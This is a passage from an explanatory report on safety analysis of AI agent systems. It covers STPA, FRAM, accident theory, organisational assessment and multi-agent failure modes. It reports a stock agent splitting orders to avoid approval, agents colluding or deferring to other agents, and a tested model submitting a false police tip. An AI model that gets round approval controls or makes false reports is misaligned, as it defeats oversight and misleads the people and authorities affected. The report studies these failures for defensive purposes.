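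The analyst first divides the work into activities and describes up to six aspects of each. For the complaints agent, the activity might be "settle a complaint":

| Aspect | Meaning | At the travel firm |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it works on | The customer's claim |
| Output | The result | A credit on the account |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The airline has confirmed the cancellation |
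| Resource | What it uses | Computing capacity |
| Control | What regulates it | The credit policy |
| Time | Limits on when or how fast it happens | A promise to reply within a day |

The analyst then links the activities. The credit policy, for example, is the output of the policy owner's work and a control on all three agents. A change in one activity can spread to others through these links.

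Suppose the firm has not yet built its shared record. Customers with a cancelled flight usually contact the three desks on different days, and the agents tend to grant about $45. The supervisor looks at each case about an hour after the first credit and freezes the case if the flight was cancelled, so that the firm doesn't pay for the same flight twice. The supervisor does this out of habit and no procedure requires it, so an analyst who works from the firm's procedures would not know about it.

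Then a storm grounds many flights. Worried customers contact all three desks within three hours. The supervisor has a long queue and takes four hours to reach each case, which is still within the firm's one-day target. The policy owner has reminded everyone to be generous to stranded passengers, so the agents grant $80 instead of $45. By the time the supervisor opens a case, the customer has received $240.

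No single change would have caused the overspend. With credits of $45, the total would have been only $135 despite the delay. If the supervisor had arrived after an hour, or the customers had spread their claims over several days, the freeze would have come before the second payment. The firm had unknowingly relied on customers claiming slowly and the supervisor arriving quickly.

An analyst who finds this pattern can recommend figures for the firm to track, such as the supervisor's delay and the number of customers who contact several desks on the same day. Carlucci and colleagues note that the firm has to check such figures over time, because a description of the controls shows only that the controls exist. They also suggest closely examining policies that shape several activities at once. If such a policy drifts, all those activities shift in the same direction. For example, even after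 the firm builds its shared record, the supervisor might approve more and more exceptions to the $150 limit, each for a good reason.

FRAM has limits when the work involves AI agents. An analyst should observe how people and systems actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so their findings are possibilities for developers to check. They also had to drop the method's assumption that technology varies little. FRAM further assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. This would not hold for an agent that deliberately worked around its controls, as the retailer's stock agent did when it split its orders to avoid approval.

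Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about safety engineering more broadly. Hollnagel promotes Safety-II, which emphasizes understanding why work usually goes well, and contrasts it with "Safety-I", which he says is what engineers do now. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. FRAM could still be useful even if she is right about the profession's history. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STPA first and FRAM afterwards. At the travel firm, STPA would produce the shared record, and FRAM would then provide a way to tell whether people were still using it as intended.

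### Adapting STPA to AI

Engineers first used STPA mainly on systems such as aircraft, where they could describe what each controller was supposed to do. Such a description is harder to write for a controller that has learned its behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and nobody writes its decision rules.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a change between runs in the rules that guide the model. The paper identifies cost as the main obstacle to wider use of this kind of analysis, which takes a lot of skilled labour.

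In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) present a more general adaptation, the PHASE guideline (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They applied ordinary STPA to three kinds of AI system and recorded what they had to change.

One was a Dutch project to warn doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspected it. It used linear regression, a simple statistical technique, and left the decision to the doctor. Rismani, the lead author, held a preliminary meeting with the developer and the data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper about the project.

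The second system, in Canada, used reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. It would work inside an artificial pancreas, with no human approving each dose. Every month for eight months, Rismani met with two researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin injection.

For the third case, the team studied text-to-image models, which some artists use to draft video storyboards. Rismani interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and experts in model development. After each analysis, Rismani checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the work.

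Rismani and colleagues had to change the first step of STPA substantially. They added social harms, such as loss of privacy or of creative diversity, to the usual list of injuries and poor performance. They drew the system boundary around how people develop and use a model rather than around the model itself. Developers can choose the training data and the design, but they have little direct control over what the model learns.

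The second step had to allow for controllers whose role depends on the setting. A sepsis warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning becomes a control action and the software becomes a controller. A change in hospital policy can therefore alter the control structure without any change to the software.

Rismani and colleagues modified little in the step that identifies unsafe control actions, but they found that the social context often mattered more than precise timing. For example, the developers of an image generator might set its safety filter too loosely because they received incomplete requirements shortly before a deadline. In the last step, the team added a type of cause that engineers seldom need to consider for an aircraft. Retraining, updates or new uses may change what an AI system can do faster than the organisation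 changes its safeguards.

Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE. The first is that it exposes hazards in the system as a whole. For instance, a sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a wrong diagnosis because a doctor misunderstood its warning. PHASE also makes analysts consider social harms early, since they have to list the losses first and others can challenge omissions.

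The third benefit is a traceable chain of responsibility. An analyst can follow a wrong diagnosis back to a gap in the data, a weakness in the model, a doctor's lack of training, or a combination of these. The fourth is that analysts can update the diagrams and look for new hazards as the system and its users change.

The three cases show that an analyst can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI. They are weaker evidence for the four benefits, because the team that designed PHASE also carried out the analyses and judged the results. None of the cases involved AI agents. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback misses some of how people or agents make decisions together or influence one another socially. This matters for harm from interaction because, if the travel firm's agents could talk to each other, one might persuade another agent,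 over which it has no authority, that a claim was valid.

### Causes in the organisation

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Two of them are that highly reliable components do not make a system safe, and that highly reliable software doesn't either, because it may reliably do the wrong thing. Leveson found that nearly all the serious accidents involving software over some twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The travel firm's requirements are also flawed, since its agents follow the limits they were given.

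The next two lessons are that a chain of events gives too narrow an account of a complex accident, and that probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate safety. Dobbe points out that training an AI model typically makes bad outputs less likely without ruling them out. He therefore recommends describing the conditions that a controller has to meet. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe it, and an adequate model of how the process works.

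Dobbe uses these conditions to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials had used an automated system to classify people by risk. Dobbe argues that the system met none of the conditions because it informed decisions with illegitimate data, took no account of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. Some families lost their homes. A better model of the process would have included those consequences, and the authorities could then have set constraints such as a proper right of appeal.

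An operator's errors also depend partly on their surroundings. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its test driver was looking at a phone. American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and too little protection against complacency, problems that replacing the driver would not have fixed.

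The last two lessons are that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, often under pressure to save money, and that blame hinders safety. Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect the drift, and a culture in which people can report problems without fear. He also warns that any model of a system can reinforce existing power relationships. In the travel firm's diagram, for example, the customer appears only as an account that the firm must not overpay. Customers who helped draw it might add a way to appeal.

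Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STAMP to classify the ways people can lose control of systems that contain AI. Several causes lie in organisations and their regulators. Safety constraints may be missing because AI develops faster than regulation or because the parties cannot agree on them. Existing constraints may be too vague to apply or out of date.

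An organisation may have good constraints and still not act on them. Barrett and colleagues describe managers who know that they should switch a system off but depend on it too heavily. If the travel firm had dismissed its complaints staff, it could hardly suspend the complaints agent in the middle of summer. Managers may also relax a rule because there have been no accidents, although they may just have been lucky. Some decisions take people so long that the system has already done the damage.

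Such weaknesses can build up for years before something triggers an accident. Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in warning against correcting only the trigger. If the travel firm responded to the storm by telling its agents to be less generous, it would still have no combined limit. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a safety review whenever the system changes.

Barrett and colleagues' classification is a set of prompts for analysts and does not show how common each cause is. It covers only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI. They leave systems with several AI agents or no single controller to future work.

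### When nobody is in charge

The second of those omissions points to an objection to the whole approach. Analysts who use STPA look for controllers with authority over a process, but an open network of agents may have nobody in charge. Suppose thousands of travellers use their own AI agents to claim compensation from dozens of travel firms, and no policy owner has authority over all the agents. The travellers' agents copy whatever wording gets the most money, and the firms' agents respond by rejecting more claims, including honest ones.

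Leveson and Thomas would reply that a control structure need not be a chain of command. Several controllers can act on the same process without controlling one another, as the travel firm's agents do. Control does not require obedience either. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but to keep a flight safe, a pilot may refuse an instruction. Leveson and Thomas also count government regulation, insurance, the courts and incentives as forms of control. Leveson and Stephanopoulos take a similar view of chemical plants, where the constraints extend from the equipment to management, regulators, insurers and legislation. On this view, an analyst could treat a regulator, an online platform or even a market as the controller of an open network.

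Other researchers have extended STPA to controllers that work as equals. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) notes that members of human teams establish roles, change who has authority and coordinate as they go, whereas current automation usually has a human supervisor and a simpler structure. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents a version called STPA-Teaming, in which the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions, including those caused by gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

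This suits the travel firm well. If two agents each grant $80 at the same moment on an empty case, each grant looks safe on its own, but together they are unsafe. Three agents that each either pay $80 or pay nothing can act in eight combinations, four of which exceed the limit. Ten agents would have 1,024, so Kopeikin uses an algorithm that groups the combinations at a more abstract level. In a study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, STPA-Teaming found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

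*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies another extension of STPA to groups of drones in a Norwegian defence programme, where observers found unclear roles and mismatched intentions between operators and autonomous agents. Aircraft and drones on a joint mission share a purpose, and someone has chosen which ones take part. The travellers' agents, however, have different owners with conflicting interests, and anyone can add another agent.

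Whether the wider reply works depends on who could act as the controller, and Dobbe's four conditions are a reasonable test of that. If all the travellers' agents had to submit claims through one online platform, its operator could meet the conditions by setting a limit on claims, seeing every claim, suspending an agent that broke the rules and learning how the agents behaved. An analyst could draw that control structure and apply STPA much as before.

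A regulator has a goal and legal powers, but may have poor feedback. If travel firms reported their claims once a year, the regulator could change the rules for the following summer but could not stop a surge that lasted an afternoon. It might also lack authority over agents run from another country. The analyst can still include the regulator and record the delay as a reason its control actions would come too late.

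Markets fit the definition least well. Prices and competition influence agents, but Leveson and Thomas say that influence is not enough, because control involves purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. A market has no goal of its own, but the operator of an exchange does and can suspend trading, so an analyst can treat the operator as a controller. If the agents deal directly with one another without an operator, calling the market a controller does not enable anyone to enforce a constraint.

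STPA can still show that a necessary controller is missing, which would help a government decide whether to create one. It is less useful for predicting what the agents will do in the meantime. As Leveson and Thomas make clear, the control structure is not a simulation, so the analyst cannot run it to see how thousands of claims and rejections would affect one another.

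## Assessing the organisation: accident theory, reliability and management

The travel firm's control diagram includes a supervisor who can freeze a case. Whether the supervisor reaches a case in time depends on how many supervisors the firm employs, how many cases each one handles and what the firm rewards them for. The firm's managers also chose the supplier and set the limits, and they decide whether to investigate an overspend or write it off. An assessor of the organisation examines these decisions because the same agents can be safe in one firm and dangerous in another.

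In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability, and gives face recognition as an example. Police in South Wales used the software at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. They also received 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten were wrong. Dietterich suggests that a police force could cope with this if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But an officer whose body camera raised the same alarm during a confrontation with someone who might be armed would have no time to check it.

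Supporters of this approach accept that agents have faults and that controls matter, but argue that management determines whether the faults are found and the controls last. An analyst can specify a shared record of credits, but managers have to pay for it, keep it running and stop staff from bypassing it on busy days. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how much good management can achieve.

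### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that good management cannot rule out catastrophe in some systems. He wrote the book after the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, however carefully people run it, and not because they are frequent.

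Such systems have two properties. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that the operators did not expect and cannot easily see. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recounts how two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which added to the operators' confusion. The second is tight coupling, in which one step follows another so quickly or directly that nobody can pause the process to think.

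Perrow compared industries by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling. A timetabling error may have odd consequences, but staff have days to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts affect each other. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling, so several small failures can combine into something the operators do not understand, and the damage can spread before they work it out.

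Perrow also argued that operators who face a puzzling interaction need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but that a tightly coupled process requires immediate responses set centrally. He doubted that one organisation could both delegate authority and centralise it well, and recommended abandoning nuclear power.

The travel firm has both properties on a small scale. Its agents interact through the customer's account, which nobody had thought of as a link between them. The coupling is tight because customers can spend a credit immediately. Holding every credit until the next morning would loosen the coupling without changing the agents, and would give the supervisor several hours to catch a second or third payment. However, a stranded passenger who needed a hotel room that night would not get the credit in time.

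### Organisations with few accidents

Partly in reaction to Perrow's work, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and electricity grids, that ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised what such high reliability organisations have in common as five principles. The middle column of the table below follows Dietterich's descriptions of the principles, and the last column applies them to the travel firm.

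| Principle | What people do | At the travel firm |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | Staff investigate a case that stopped at $145 |
| Reluctance to simplify | Ask people with different expertise to interpret the same event | Finance and complaints staff both examine a rise in credits |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing | Somebody watches the total paid out during a storm |
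| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising together | Supervisors rehearse a day with the agents switched off |
| Under-specified structures | Let the person with the right expertise decide, and let anyone halt work | A junior clerk can suspend all three agents |

These habits are expensive. An aircraft carrier can drill its crew continually, but a travel firm that bought AI agents to save on staff may have no employees left to take part in drills.

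### How warnings go unnoticed

Perrow described accidents that operators could hardly have foreseen, but the British sociologist Barry Turner found that somebody had often seen at least part of the danger. His *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) uses official inquiries into British accidents to describe an "incubation period", sometimes lasting years, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about safety accumulate and nobody acts on them. Different departments hold different pieces of the information. Staff explain away what does not fit, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders, until something happens that nobody can explain away.

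One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where in 1966 a heap of waste from a coal mine slid onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people. Three years earlier, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

At the travel firm, the incubation period might be a quiet spring. The finance team notices that loyalty credits have risen and attributes the rise to a marketing campaign. The supervisor is freezing more cases than usual. A customer writes to return one of the two credits she received, and the complaints agent thanks her. No one sees all three signs, so the firm doesn't discover the problem until the first big storm.

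Williams and Yampolskiy also describe Scott Snook's idea of "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedures because their own ways of working are more efficient. Teams that no longer coordinate closely may manage well for years, but this becomes dangerous when an emergency suddenly requires them to work together again.

### Can good management prevent the accident?

Reliability researchers respond to Perrow's dilemma by arguing that an organisation can centralise its goals and leave many decisions to the people on the spot, who are likely to choose well if they have a shared culture and constant training. They also recommend redundancy, such as a second person who checks the first, whereas Perrow warned that every additional safeguard can add unexpected interactions. This disagreement applies to Dietterich's proposals that AI systems watch the human team for complacency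 and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. On Perrow's view, such a monitor would be one more component that could act at the wrong moment.

Safety records do not settle the argument, because Perrow's supporters can say of a good one that the accident has not happened yet, and the reliability school can say that an organisation that has an accident was no longer highly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he reported a series of alarming near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better.

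Williams and Yampolskiy summarise an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile Perrow's theory with reliability research by considering time. An accident that is bound to happen may matter little in practice if the expected wait is much longer than the system's working life. For example, a plant with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year has about a 0.4% chance over 40 years. A thousand such plants would have about four catastrophes in that time, so the low figure is more reassuring to the owner of one plant than to the public. In this account, reliability research explains how an organisation resists drift, and Perrow's theory applies after drift has gone a long way and a crisis suddenly tightens the coupling.

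Nancy Leveson, whose STAMP model treats accidents as failures of control, rejects parts of both theories. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and three co-authors argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety. The travel firm's agents are reliable but still overspend. Leveson and her co-authors think Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers can often design complexity and coupling out of a system. They think the reliability school is too optimistic, because some of its model organisations ran systems that designers had already simplified. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors and strictly limits how aircraft pass from one to the next.

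Leveson's criticism matters when assessing the travel firm, because a vigilant supervisor is a poor substitute for holding credits overnight or blocking the third payment. But the firm's managers still have to choose the safer design, and they are unlikely to do so if the warnings never reach them.

### Five sources of risk in one crash

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) applied these theories to the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg. Macrae collected 48 public documents: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and its safety reviewers, and 23 press reports. He labelled every contributing factor in them, grouped the labels into broader patterns over several rounds, and compared the result with existing theories of accidents.

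The car hit Herzberg when she was 2.1 feet short of being clear of it. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the record of her movement it needed to predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it waited one second in case of a false alarm, then sounded a warning but did not brake hard, because Uber had disabled emergency braking for imminent collisions and relied on the human operator.

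Macrae sorts the sources of risk into five domains, whose initials give his framework its name, SOTEC.

| Domain | Where the risk comes from | A finding from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts depend on one another | Each misclassification deprived the next stage of the software of the data it needed |
| Organisational | Roles, supervision and rules | Uber had no safety management system for its road tests |
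| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the death |
| Epistemic | What people know or fail to learn | Staff reportedly left serious near misses unreviewed for days |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Employees who thought the cars unsafe had no authority to ground them |

The domains are most useful for tracing how one decision led to another. Uber's managers reportedly wanted to log as many miles as possible, which contributed to their decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. They also wanted passengers to have a smooth ride, with at most one "bad experience" per trip, and this was reportedly the reason for the restrictions on braking. An engineer working through a list of components would find the one-second delay, but Macrae's method leads the assessor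 to the reason it was added.

He concludes from the near misses that an organisation should operate a system only as much as it can learn from. Uber's fleet was producing surprises faster than staff could review them, and a few days before the crash a manager had advised against driving the cars more than necessary. By the same rule, the travel firm would let the agents handle no more cases than somebody can sample and follow up.

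Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one accident. The evidence also varies in quality. Federal investigators established the facts about the braking, but much of the evidence on Uber's culture comes from journalists' interviews with current and former staff.

### Lessons from other disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, draws on a wider range of disasters, including Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. They argue that people usually knew about the hazard and the organisation failed to act, rather than that these events were freak combinations nobody could have foreseen. This view is closer to Turner's than to Perrow's.

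They group the causes into six "unlearned lessons". Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a hurry and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they push responsibility down to the system's operators. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank failed after selling bonds at a loss.

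The last lesson applies especially to firms that keep a "human in the loop". If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that a patient must not take, the hospital may blame the nurse for missing the mistake, even if the nurse had neither the time nor the information to catch it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

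Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot simply install a safety culture. Appointing an official critic, for example, may achieve little, because experiments on team decisions have found that dissent has limited effects when colleagues regard it as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence. It also helps if the organisation agrees in advance which concerns will stop a launch, so that nobody has to win the same argument each time.

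This collection includes only cases that ended badly, so it cannot show how many organisations rushed, ignored a warning and suffered no harm. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. The reliability researchers had the opposite problem because they chose organisations with good records. Both bodies of work are better at suggesting where an assessor should look than at predicting which firm will have an accident.

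### What an assessor examines

The assessor reads contracts, job descriptions, staffing plans and incident records, then interviews people at several levels to find out whether the documents match the work. The assessor also checks whether each important limit has a named person responsible for it, with the authority and time to enforce it.

Another basic check is separation of duties, which means that whoever starts an important action cannot also approve it. The travel firm's agents break this rule because each one decides whether a claim is valid and then pays it.

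The assessor also examines how the firm handles near misses. If a busy firm has no reports of them, that is a bad sign. Staff are more likely to report near misses if they don't expect punishment. Macrae notes that aviation strictly separates learning from liability, so nobody can use information shared for safety to punish the people who supplied it.

Supplier checks have become more important because, as Reid and colleagues observe, an organisation can now buy agents without having any technical expertise. It may then have nobody who can question the supplier's claims. Kroll and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's assurance that failures are unlikely can create a false sense of control. The assessor should therefore ask what tests support the assurance, who hears about changes to the model, and whether the organisation can suspend an agent without the supplier's help.

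A management-system standard turns such checks into a routine. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An organisation that follows it must assign responsibilities for AI, assess the risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Senior managers must review the results. The standard's list of controls also covers relations with suppliers and a way for staff to report concerns.

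Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against ISO 31000. The certificate applies to the management system and does not show that any particular agent is safe. A certified travel firm could still have its conflicting limits if nobody had noticed them. Following the standard makes the firm more likely to notice them, provided that passing the audit is not its only aim.

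An assessor who visited the travel firm might find that three managers are each responsible for one agent and nobody is responsible for the total. The complaints manager gets a bonus for closing cases quickly, and so has a reason to resist any check that slows payments. The supervisor froze 30 cases in the spring but reported none of them, because the first question on the incident form is who was at fault. The supplier had told the IT department about a change to the loyalty agent, but the policy owner never heard about it.

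The assessor would recommend making the policy owner responsible for the combined total, removing the first question from the form, and ending the bonus. These steps would not produce the shared record of credits. The firm still needs an analysis of its controls for that.

### Are agents like employees?

Firms already know how to manage staff, so they may be tempted to manage agents the same way. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicting that every company's IT department will become "the [Human Resources] department of AI agents".

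Some of what firms already know also applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues give the examples of limiting each role to the permissions it needs, separating duties, keeping records for audit, and checking suppliers and business partners. They add that somebody should answer for each agent's actions, as managers answer for their teams.

Xian and colleagues find further parallels in how firms divide up work. A group of medical agents can be organised like a hospital, with one agent for each specialism, or like a production line, with one agent for each step of a diagnosis. Specialists can debate a difficult case, while a fixed sequence of steps is easier to check. Groups of agents, like firms, also become harder to coordinate as they grow. Three agents form three pairs that might misunderstand each other, while ten form 45.

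However, Xian and colleagues insist that such principles must be "machine-compatible", because agents lack human experience and do not keep consistently to their assigned roles in long exchanges. They propose a test for whether a principle helps:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)].

Here S is the system of agents, H is the new principle, H₀ is the old arrangement and R is a measure of performance. The principle is worth adopting if it raises average performance over a set of tasks, so the choice of tasks and measure is crucial. If the travel firm separated approval from payment and tested the change on 200 ordinary claims, it might conclude only that the agents had become slower. The benefit would appear in a storm, which the test did not include.

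The analogy is least reliable where a practice depends on human limitations or motives. A supervisor who takes two minutes to review a credit can check 30 an hour, which may be enough for a few clerks, but three agents could issue 600 in an hour. Reid and colleagues argue that oversight has to rely more on automatic limits, since an error can spread through a system before anyone has read the first alert.

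Two copies of one model, unlike most human colleagues, can share every blind spot, so separating duties between them may achieve little. Assigning the duties to different models helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would expect. A study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

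Managers also learn whom to trust by working with people for months, but an agent may start several others and disappear within ten minutes. According to Reid and colleagues, agents tend to treat a request from another agent as authorised, so they can keep acting on a mistaken instruction after the agent that issued it is gone. An assessor should check that every permission and record can be traced to a lasting owner, such as the team that launched the agent.

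An employee who pays a false claim may lose their job or face prosecution, and knowing this makes most people more careful. Reid and colleagues point out that such deterrents do not apply to agents. The firm can switch off the complaints agent, but this does not give the bookings agent a reason to behave better. Any deterrent has to target the people and companies that build and run the agents. High reliability practices are limited in the same way, because they depend on people who worry about accidents and speak up. An agent will raise an alarm about a strange pattern only if its training or instructions lead it to do so.

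### A false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in 2026 shows how slowly an organisation can learn what its agent has done. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip about a real case, which Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes as saying, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

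Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip only after more than two months. If that is right, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, and the company then took no more than about three weeks to tell the police.

The police had not known about the tip either. They searched their records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached a detective. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

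Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other cases and describes their real-world impact as "minimal". The company said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also changed its training and restricted some kinds of internet access during tests.

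"Minimal" is a fair description of the outcome, since no detective spent time on the tip. A reliability researcher would still treat it as a near miss, and publishing it follows Macrae's recommendation to companies for such events. An assessor would want to know who approved tests on live websites, how soon anyone read the records of the model's actions, and whether staff knew whom to contact outside the company. The dates alone do not show whether Anthropic had too few reviewers or the reviewers were looking for something else. Early detection depended largely on the company, because the model had left the form's name and contact fields blank.

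## Assessing the whole population of agents and people

A travel firm can reorganise its staff and change the limits on its own agents, but not on the agents its customers use. Those agents can leave everyone worse off even if each one serves its owner well.

Suppose a passenger on a cancelled flight normally receives $80. An agent that appeals gets its owner $100, as long as few other agents do the same. If most of them appeal, airlines recover the cost by paying less: $60 to passengers who appeal and $40 to those who don't. An agent gains $20 by appealing whatever the others do, so they all appeal, and every passenger ends up with $60 instead of $80. A test of any one agent would show it making the best choice for its owner.

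The case for assessing the whole population is that, as Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Each agent has information about only part of the situation. Agents also adapt to one another, so a stable pattern can break down even if none of them is faulty. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report covered only agents under one organisation's control, and their 2026 report went on to consider agents under shared rules or no common authority.

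### Six ways a group can fail

Cascading reliability failures, one of six failure modes described in the 2025 report, start with the uneven abilities of language models. A model may write expert code and then fail at a simple web page, and a small change in the wording of a request can change its answer. A human colleague would probably question an odd figure, but an agent tends to accept it and build on it, which is how the manufacturer's misread chart led to a fleet of booked trucks.

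Communication can fail even when every agent has correct information. Ordinary language leaves things out, and an agent that receives an incomplete message may invent the missing detail instead of asking. If one agent writes "set the counter", another may set the wrong counter, or set the right one to the wrong value. In the imagined power cut, the damage came from two meanings of the word "stable". Small misunderstandings add up when a message passes through several agents, none of which sees the whole task.

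Monoculture collapse can happen without agents exchanging messages. The bank's five fraud detectors missed the same fraud because they shared a base model. Using different models helps only partly, since developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods. Reid and colleagues point out that a cautious decision can increase this risk. A government that adopts one well-tested agent everywhere makes testing and control easier, but any flaw then affects every department at once.

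Conformity bias also leads agents to agree on a wrong answer, but here their messages to one another cause the agreement. Language models tend to be agreeable, so when one agent confidently states a weak idea, the next may endorse it, and each endorsement adds to the pressure on the rest. Reid and colleagues imagine a consulting firm that asks a panel of agents to plan a product launch. One agent argues early for an aggressive social-media campaign, and the others elaborate on it. None develops alternatives, such as trade shows, and the final plan misses the channels that suit the market. Voting would not necessarily help, because agents that can see one another's votes may conform there too.

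Some groups fail because their members have a deficient theory of mind: they are poor at working out what others know, want and will do. In another of the report's examples, a retailer uses separate agents to forecast sales, order stock and set prices. The forecasting agent detects a craze for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. Neither the stock agent nor the pricing agent anticipates how the other will respond to the forecast. The stock agent places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%, and demand collapses as the consoles arrive.

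Better models would probably help with most of these problems, but they might make mixed motive dynamics worse. This failure comes from agents that effectively pursue targets that only approximate what the organisation wants. The retailer's stock agent did this when it split its orders into purchases of $9,999, and a more capable agent might have found that trick sooner. The risk is greatest among agents that interact for a long time and can adapt to each other's tactics.

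### Sorting failures by the agents' goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of the report's case studies, two driving models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other had learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

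Conflict involves agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. The passengers' outcome fits this definition, since all the agents' owners would have preferred the $80. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, for example if the pricing agents of rival travel firms learned to keep fares high.

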